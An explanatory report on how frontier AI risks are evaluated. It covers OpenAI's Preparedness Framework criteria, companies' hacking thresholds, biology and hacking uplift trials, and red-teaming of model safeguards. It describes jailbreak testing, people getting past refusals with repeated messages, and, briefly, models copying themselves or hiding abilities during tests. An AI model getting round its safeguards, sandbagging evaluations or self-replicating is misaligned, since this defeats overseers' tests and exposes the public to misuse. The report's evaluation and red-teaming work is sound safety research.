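- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
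- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of actor, using older tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The German fraud meets some of these criteria. The path is plausible, the quality of the writing is measurable, and the fraud might count as net new, since in 2021 a small gang would have struggled to write convincingly in twenty languages at almost no cost. But the losses are far below hundreds of billions of dollars, they build up gradually, and a bank can refund a victim. OpenAI therefore leaves fraud of this kind to its ordinary rules and monitoring.

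Three areas met all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). OpenAI also created research categories for capabilities that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. For these, it promises to develop the threat models and look for better tests. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this group, explaining that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain. The other research categories mostly concern what a model might do by itself, such as copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests.

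The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a wider scope. It tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It also committed OpenAI to a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version replaces that search with a general risk assessment, a periodic review of the categories, and a further review whenever OpenAI learns something significant.

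OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It argued that many of the risks need a response from society as a whole and do not meet its definition of severe harm. It now addresses persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, instructing its models not to manipulate political views, and investigating influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from.

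### Focus and its cost

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". There is a good practical argument for this. Capability thresholds determine whether a company may release a product, so the people applying them must be able to tell when a model has crossed one. Without a test that can show this, a threshold either never takes effect or takes effect whenever someone feels uneasy. A shorter list also leaves more time for each threat model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, credits the new version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

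Persuasion is hard to measure with this kind of test because its effect depends on an audience the test does not include. After release, the company can learn more by watching for accounts that run coordinated campaigns, unless the model is open-weight.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many of the effects of persuasion, but doesn't see that as a reason for OpenAI to stop tracking it. Under the 2023 version of the framework, a model was rated Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Society could hardly prepare for such a model after its release. In thezvi's view, the framework is meant to track dangers long before they become problems.

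That objection is strong if such a model is possible, which nobody has shown. But uncertainty about whether a danger will arrive is a reason to study it. OpenAI already had research categories for dangers it did not know how to measure, and it could have made persuasion one of them, as it did with nuclear weapons. This would have committed OpenAI to work on a threat model without delaying any releases.

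Of the five criteria, severity depends on the harm, but measurability depends partly on how much researchers have learned so far. A serious danger can therefore fail the measurability criterion because nobody has built a test for it. The fifth criterion can similarly exclude harms that accumulate slowly, such as years of fraud or a gradual loss of trust in what people read, which may do great damage without ever being immediate or beyond repair. The criteria work well for deciding what should stop a release, but less well for deciding what to investigate. OpenAI gave up its dedicated search for unknown risks, which made it more likely to find only the dangers it already knows how to describe.

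### How other companies set their thresholds

Companies that agree hacking is a danger can still define that danger very differently. These are hacking thresholds that four companies had published by February 2026, as the Frontier Model Forum lists them, along with OpenAI's High threshold.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |
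| Anthropic | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network by itself, exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud (three separate thresholds) |
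| OpenAI | Remove bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |

Anthropic's definition describes technical feats, so a tester can set up a network and see whether the model gets through it unnoticed. But the definition does not specify an attacker or an amount of harm, so it leaves out much of the threat model. Google DeepMind's definition refers to additional expected harm, which is closer to what people fear. To apply it, the company needs estimates of attacks and damage that a capability test does not supply.

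The Forum finds the same trade-off between types of threshold. The amount of computing used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing does not always mean more risk. A threshold for risk itself would be the most direct but the hardest to apply. Most companies use capability thresholds as a compromise. Their definitions often describe a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or one that carries out a whole attack by itself.

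The frameworks generally lack thresholds for skilled and well-funded groups, although the Forum acknowledges that these may be able to do the most harm. A state hacking team may need less help than a beginner, and it may have political reasons for restraint. But if the team is limited mainly by how many flaws its staff can find in a year, a model like Astra could remove that limit. The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of help to a great many beginners, who might together overwhelm defenders even if no single one does much damage. Companies have not agreed on what "significant" uplift means, so two of them could draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

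Meta is the only company in the table with an explicit threshold for fraud. One gang writing to German pensioners would not reach it, but thousands of such gangs might. OpenAI and Meta would probably agree about how well a model writes German, but they differ over whether the possible fraud losses belong in a framework for the most serious risks.

### Who checks the threat models

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews and approves the company's threat models, which outside experts help to inform. OpenAI's framework also provides for outside organisations to test its models' capabilities and the strength of its safeguards in some cases, and the group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence it receives. But the framework does not provide for outsiders to validate the threat models themselves.

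This is a weak point, because every later test depends on the threat model. If the group has chosen the wrong bottleneck, an outside laboratory can measure the corresponding capability perfectly and still miss the danger. A second team that drew up its own list of steps, without seeing OpenAI's, would be more likely to notice the mistake. OpenAI couldn't publish every detail, since a good account of how to overcome the obstacles to an attack would also help an attacker, but it could show the full version to a few vetted outsiders.

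Stelling and colleagues scored the written policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that are already in other companies' policies.

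Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so OpenAI's 2025 framework is typical. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated limit, outsiders cannot check whether a threshold is in the right place.

The scores measure what companies have put in writing, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. Aviation is a demanding standard for a young industry, since aviation engineers have learned from decades of accidents. But the comparison among the companies does not depend on aviation, and it shows how far most of them fall short of their competitors.

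### What the law requires

Companies wrote the first of these frameworks voluntarily, but the European Union and California have since made them part of the law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Code asks them to develop risk scenarios for each serious risk they identify, which gives them a legal incentive to do threat modelling. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but gives them more freedom in how they describe the path to harm.

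Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Unless regulators insist on detail, the fines could discourage companies from writing the specific threat models that would be most useful, because a promise to test for a particular attack by a particular date is much easier to break than a promise to consider risks "as appropriate."

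OpenAI responded to both sets of rules in May 2026 with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its financial threshold is hundreds of times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach. The German fraud still falls outside the new framework because its losses come from many small crimes rather than a single incident.

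The new document covers four kinds of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so the document restores, under another name, much of what OpenAI had removed in 2025. For the first three risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation, it gives no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory", and says that monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. OpenAI lists persuasion as a risk again because of the law, but it still has no threshold at which a persuasive model would need stronger safeguards.

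### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached it. Astra reached that level for cybersecurity before the update. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework and needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

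The new version does not appear to be out as of early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's practices for research, internal use and public release.

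So far, OpenAI has mainly described changes that guard against unauthorised action by its own models during training. The August announcement does not mention persuasion, a search for unknown risks or outside review of threat models.

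## Controlled trials: whether people do better with a model's help

A threat model includes a guess about where an attacker would get stuck and whether an AI model would get them past that point. Researchers can test part of this guess by giving a model to some volunteers and not others, then comparing how the groups do at a harmless task that resembles one step of the attack. People who work on AI safety usually call this an uplift trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats such labels as colloquial because they don't specify how researchers designed a study or what quantity they estimated. Some studies that companies call uplift trials have no group working without the model.

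### How a trial isolates the model's contribution

Suppose researchers want to know how much a model would help the gang behind the German fraud. They recruit 200 people who speak no German and ask each to write a message that could pass as a letter from a bank. They choose 100 at random who may use the model. The other 100, the control group, have the ordinary internet, including free translation websites. German speakers then judge the messages without knowing who had the model.

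If 60 of the 100 messages written with the model pass, and 50 of the 100 written without it, the model has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have seen 60 convincing messages and might have credited the model with all of them, although most of these people could have managed with a translation website.

Trials assign people to groups by lottery because those who choose to use a model may also be younger, keener or better with computers. If volunteers picked their own groups, nobody could tell whether the model or these traits caused a difference in results. A lottery spreads such traits evenly on average, but with only ten people it can easily put the three best writers in the same group.

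Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple measure, the uplift ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

In the example, U is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, but in a small trial it may only mean that the control group was too small to include anyone capable. U also doesn't show how common success is, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5.

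They also want researchers to test the model by itself. Suppose the model alone writes 90 passable messages out of 100, while people using it managed 60. Dividing 60 by 90, the better of the two unaided scores, gives about 0.67. Any value below 1 means that the person and the model together did worse than the better of them did alone.

No ethical trial can ask volunteers to defraud pensioners or make a dangerous virus, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. A stand-in is useful only if people who do well at it would also do well at the real task, which nobody can check directly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest at least checking that performance on the stand-in predicts performance on other, similar harmless tasks.

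### The Active Site laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out what to do and which materials to use.

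Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on that group's devices. Before random assignment, all participants took the same four-hour course on using language models.

The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. The researchers had registered their main outcome, whether a participant completed all three core tasks, in advance, so they could not choose a different one after seeing the results.

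Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The trial therefore gave no evidence that models helped people complete the sequence.

People with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Even that difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance.

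Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, which includes both a modest harm and a substantial benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

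The results favored the models most when the tasks were broken into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of people with models than without them got at least that far. These results depend on one another, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the fourth, so an early lead carries through to later steps. But the pattern held across tasks, which suggests that models helped people get started and get further even when they did not finish.

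### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Nine people in the trial, counting both groups, completed the core tasks. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete them. At the planned rate, about 31 people in the model group would have finished, but only four did. The trial therefore rules out an effect as large as the one it was designed to detect.

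The trial does not rule out a smaller effect that might still matter. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If the models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. For the main outcome, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it.

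A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. People often read such a result as "no difference", which can be dangerous in safety work. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be worrying and claim safety only if the data exclude an effect of that size. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase, which the Active Site results exclude, but those results are not enough to exclude a doubling. Choosing the threshold means judging how bad the harm would be and how many people might attempt it, which no trial can settle.

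The low completion rates are not entirely reassuring, because five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks using only the internet, without AI. Growing cells was much easier for novices than Active Site had expected. Experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do, and the control group's results provided a figure to work from.

That figure does not measure how many novices could make a real weapon. Success was easier than it would be for an attacker because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than carrying out one project from start to finish. Other conditions made success harder, since participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, and the trial ended after eight weeks, while a determined person could keep trying for years.

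The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in a reassuring result, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The registered outcome and blind assessment also left little room for anyone to bias the results.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "Dual-use" knowledge serves both legitimate research and misuse. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people could solve entirely at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval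 2.63 to 6.87).

The study had two small groups of participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between working with models and working without them. Comparing each person's results with and without models removes the effect of differences in ability, which would be a serious problem in a group of ten, but ten people are still not representative of anyone else. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, to do longer design and coding tasks with or without models.

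Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The experts had the internet but no models, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. The comparison shows that models can make up for missing training when people have time to use them, but experts given as much time might have done better.

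Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, as in the invented fraud example, where people with the model produced 60 passable messages and the model alone produced 90. The novices must have asked the wrong questions, rejected good answers or added mistakes of their own. The 4.16-fold gain may therefore understate what a more skilful user, or someone who copied out the model's answer, would have achieved.

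Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards. These participants were describing their own experience with test questions, many of which would look like ordinary science, so the figure does not show that nine in ten people could get help with an actual attack. But safeguards against misuse in biology also have to handle questions that look like ordinary science, and this evidence suggests that the safeguards in use in 2025 failed to block most of them.

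### Why the two studies differ

The participants could use many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The differences lie mostly in what people had to do and how the researchers counted success.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57, in groups of 10 and 47 |
| Time allowed | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
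| Type of work | Physical tasks in a laboratory | Problems solved at a computer |
| Main outcome | Share of people completing all three core tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of problems |
| Main result | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| 95% interval | 0.74 to 2.62 for the pooled estimate | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The two intervals estimate different quantities, even though they almost touch. In the computer study, a model can supply the finished answer, and the novice gets full credit for passing it on. In the laboratory, a participant still has to handle the equipment and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

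The choice of outcome measure widened the gap. An accuracy score rises with each additional correct answer, but a novice who completes two core tasks instead of one still counts as a failure under Active Site's main measure. The models helped most clearly with growing cells, which more than half of the control group managed anyway. Other tasks stopped nearly everyone, so this help could do little to raise the overall success rate, the bottleneck effect described in the previous section.

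The Scale AI study also had more statistical power for its size because its participants gave many answers, each of which added some information. Active Site recorded a single yes-or-no result per person for its main outcome, and almost all of the results were no.

Users' skill matters too, but its effect is harder to determine. Some participants in the Scale AI study had experience in testing language models, while Active Site's had at least a four-hour course. In Active Site's model group, 40% never uploaded an image, though images might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. Yet participants who used models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. More use evidently didn't help people who couldn't tell good advice from bad.

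Much of the advice was also bad. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One of the core tasks began with a planning step that required only a computer, in which participants had to choose their materials and a method. In the model group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task, which made it look as if a lack of practical skill had stopped the other 44.

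The notebooks showed, however, that many people had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies.

This weakens the explanation that models are good at written work and people fail at the laboratory work. People using models often went wrong in a written step, where one would expect models to do well, and Rodriguez and colleagues found consequential mistakes in the models' advice. Practical skill still mattered, because 17 people with a workable plan failed anyway. The 41% may also overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But better models can remove the obstacle of poor advice, and Rodriguez and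 colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

### Trials of hacking

Hacking requires no laboratory, since both the model's work and the attack happen on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who had different levels of skill, tried to complete three attacks on practice systems from start to finish. Half of them had AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

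Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this too could have been due to chance.

AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, the trial may have missed part of AI's effect on risk. A model that makes hacking less daunting could also lead more people to try it, but everyone in the trial had already agreed to take part.

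Refusals slowed people down but didn't stop them. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more further messages to get past a refusal. The study therefore measured uplift from a model with its safeguards partly working, whereas Active Site measured it with the models' classifiers off.

The results were out of date within weeks of publication. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using two models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when a process got stuck. A few months earlier, people with technical training had failed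 some of these challenges after up to eight hours with a chatbot.

This was a capability test rather than a trial with people, and the practice systems had no defenders watching for intruders. Sperisen and colleagues also note that some beginners may still find it daunting to install an agent. But the comparison shows how a trial of people working with a chatbot can mislead: the person may be the weaker part of the pair, and a better tool can take over most of their work. For these challenges, measuring how much a model improves a novice's hacking is no longer useful, because success now depends on whether the novice knows how to start an agent and has one that won't refuse the task.

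### Trials run by AI companies

Anthropic was an early user of uplift trials. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial at only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, which had tested its Claude 4 models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose because they were the most accessible alternative to a model. The other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

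According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. That was a reasonable use of weak evidence, since a mistake would mostly have meant some extra security. But the trials were a poor measurement of uplift, because one unusually able participant in a group of eight accounts for an eighth of the average. They also assessed plans on paper, and even a good plan is far from a weapon.

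Anthropic's trials in 2026 have used newer models and more skilled people, but the groups are still small. To test Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The main safeguard against wishful scoring was a detailed marking scheme that listed 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The six people in the control group had only the internet. The 12 who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols but still made 4.3 fatal errors on average, and nobody in either group produced a complete protocol.

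Some of the other figures show how unreliable such comparisons are. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors, while people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. The newer model may have been worse at the task, but the earlier participants also had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work, and with about ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts, about the same as the PhD biologists using it.

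For Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. It also ran an exercise in which teams defended a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of three teams of general biologists with the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

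Every team in the crop exercise had the model, so the exercise tested whether the model evened out differences in expertise, not how much it helped. Anthropic still counted the result among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might substitute for rare specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though which group wins seems to depend on a handful of people. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, so both rounds suggest that the gap between generalists and specialists is small when everyone has the model.

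The September tests with people relied on the crop exercise and on experts' ratings of how much the model had helped them. Seven of the nine participants in the exercise thought they could not have completed it without the model. They may be right, but there was no control group to test this. Such opinions can be unreliable. Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, participants without a model became more confident that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less sure that it had.

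Anthropic gives short tests limited weight. The company notes in its assessment of Mythos 5 that AI tends to perform worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and that getting a model's best scientific work still takes expertise in both the science and the model. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but it will weaken as models need less guidance. A company that stands to profit from releasing a model also has an incentive to accept the argument, which is a reason to have outsiders run the larger trials.

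### Who gains most from a model

The trials differ on whether novices or trained people gain more. In RAND's hacking trial, novices gained more on the easiest attack. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's chemistry testers also found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users who already knew more.

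Both can be true if the gain depends on how hard the task is for the person doing it. Trained people already succeed at easy tasks, so novices have more room to improve. On hard tasks, the model's mistakes become the obstacle, and only someone with training can spot them. Active Site's trial found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but it can't settle the question because it deliberately recruited people with hardly any experience and could check for this effect only on the task of growing cells.

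Most large trials recruit novices, who are numerous and easier to find than experts. These trials help with thresholds written for novices, such as OpenAI's High level in biology. They provide little evidence about how much a model would help a state programme or a small group of trained scientists, who start much closer to being able to cause harm. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the Active Site trial's senior researchers considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight because the results could be dangerous.

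### How far the results have aged

Both biology studies describe models from 2025. Active Site's participants got GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. By early December 2026, the models they mostly used were well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The 5.2% completion rate should therefore not reassure anyone about Astra or the latest Claude models. The reanalysis is evidence that uplift is likely greater with newer models, which give better advice on at least one step that held people back, but it cannot show how many more novices would finish.

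Other parts of the evidence stay useful for longer. Active Site's control group had no AI, so its results do not depend on any model, and researchers could use them to decide how large a later trial should be. The gap between a model's score and what people can do with it is also still worth measuring, though it may shrink quickly, as it did in RAND's hacking challenges.

The meaning of "ordinary internet access" has also changed. Active Site had to block AI summaries to keep its control group free of AI, and few people outside a trial now search the web without seeing them. An internet-only group therefore has the same drawback as OpenAI's 2021 baseline. To judge a single release, researchers would need another group using the best model already freely available.

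The main practical difficulty is that these trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and a team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial's $1.9 million cost is less of an obstacle than its speed or the shortage of people who can run such trials well. METR puts that cost in the same range as leading biology benchmarks, and testing another model with people already recruited adds little to it.

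METR's account proposes running large trials of several models at once, about twice a year. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether they were still interpreting the benchmark scores correctly. Safeguards take months to build, so they would have to be ready before a trial showed they were needed. The plan depends on companies being able to respond to a bad result by tightening the safeguards on a model already in use. They can't do this with an open-weight model, so trials of open-weight models would have to take place before release.

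## Red-teaming: trying to misuse a model before others do

Active Site and Anthropic switched off some or all of the models' safeguards for their biology trials, so the results show what a model can do for someone the safeguards don't stop. Red teams mostly test whether the safeguards can be bypassed.

### Three different jobs

In exploratory red-teaming, testers look for whatever harms are possible, including ones nobody has thought of. Their instructions can be very loose. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 published exercises and methods, including one from Anthropic in 2022 that told people to "make the AI behave badly".

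Safeguard testing starts from a list of harms the developer has decided to prevent, and testers try to get the model to help cause them. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different prohibited requests with little or no change.

In a simulated operation, testers or an AI agent try to carry out a whole attack on practice systems. Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking scenarios of this kind, and Astra completed nine at least once. Testers often switch off the safeguards for such exercises, as AISI did in July, so a success does not show that a criminal could get the same help from the public product.

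People easily mistake a result from one of these jobs for a result from another. If a tester gets a model to write the German bank message, the safeguards have failed, but the gang has not received any money. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that most exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anyone could use it. For Astra, OpenAI also checked whether a jailbroken model could still do the work. This check is useful because a jailbreak can get a model to cooperate but make its work worse. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench.

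### Who the testers are

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review of practice across the leading developers, identifies five kinds of safeguard. Developers filter a model's training data and then train the model further, for instance to refuse harmful requests. Once people are using the model, developers monitor it and control who has access. The fifth safeguard is testing before release, which helps developers decide the release conditions and design the other safeguards. Different testers are good at finding different faults in these safeguards.

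A company's own staff can have the most access to its models and safeguards. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the internal policies its safeguards enforce. This helped them understand why an attack had failed and adapt it. But staff also know which risks worry their employer and may test mainly for those. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds that testers who own shares in the developer have a reason not to obstruct a release.

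Outside specialists have less of a stake in the launch. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI told them which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI values that such firms return for successive launches and get to know its policies. That familiarity may also lead them to look for weaknesses in the same places each time.

Government institutes can get unusually deep access. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), an unofficial summary of an OpenAI post, UK AISI used non-public testing resources and met with the company about weekly while it tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testing used OpenAI's definition of biological misuse, so dangers outside it may not have been examined.

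Bounty hunters are members of the public whom a company pays for each jailbreak they report. They are numerous and varied, and being paid per jailbreak gives them a reason to persist, but little reason to look for harms that carry no reward. Researchers who find a flaw outside such a programme may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that there is no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about a jailbreak, so companies presumably never hear of some of them.

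Automated attackers are models that write jailbreaks, check the results and try again. They can test far more variations than people can. In one part of OpenAI's automated testing, Astra alone used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, not counting the computing used by the attackers. Scoring is often the weak point, because when another model judges the answers, harmful answers that the judge fails to detect count as safe.

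### What recent tests found

Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The widths of these intervals suggest that the test used a few hundred prompts. Chance does not explain the gap, but the choice of prompts may explain part of it. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol faced attacks designed for models like it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so they are a reasonable check on whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks.

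Even if only the remaining 8.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has a separate, stricter test in which an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

Scale AI tested six models in September 2026 with 1,849 prompts written by people. A language model judged the answers, counting one as a violation if it served an offensive cyber purpose and was specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two of those stayed under 1%.

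Each of Scale's prompts was a single message. Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and scoring each conversation as a whole, because attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless. Scale's percentages could therefore understate how often a model would fail against a patient attacker. They also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. A model that fails 1% of Scale's prompts is not necessarily safer than Astra, which failed 8.5% of a set that other models had written to be as difficult as possible.

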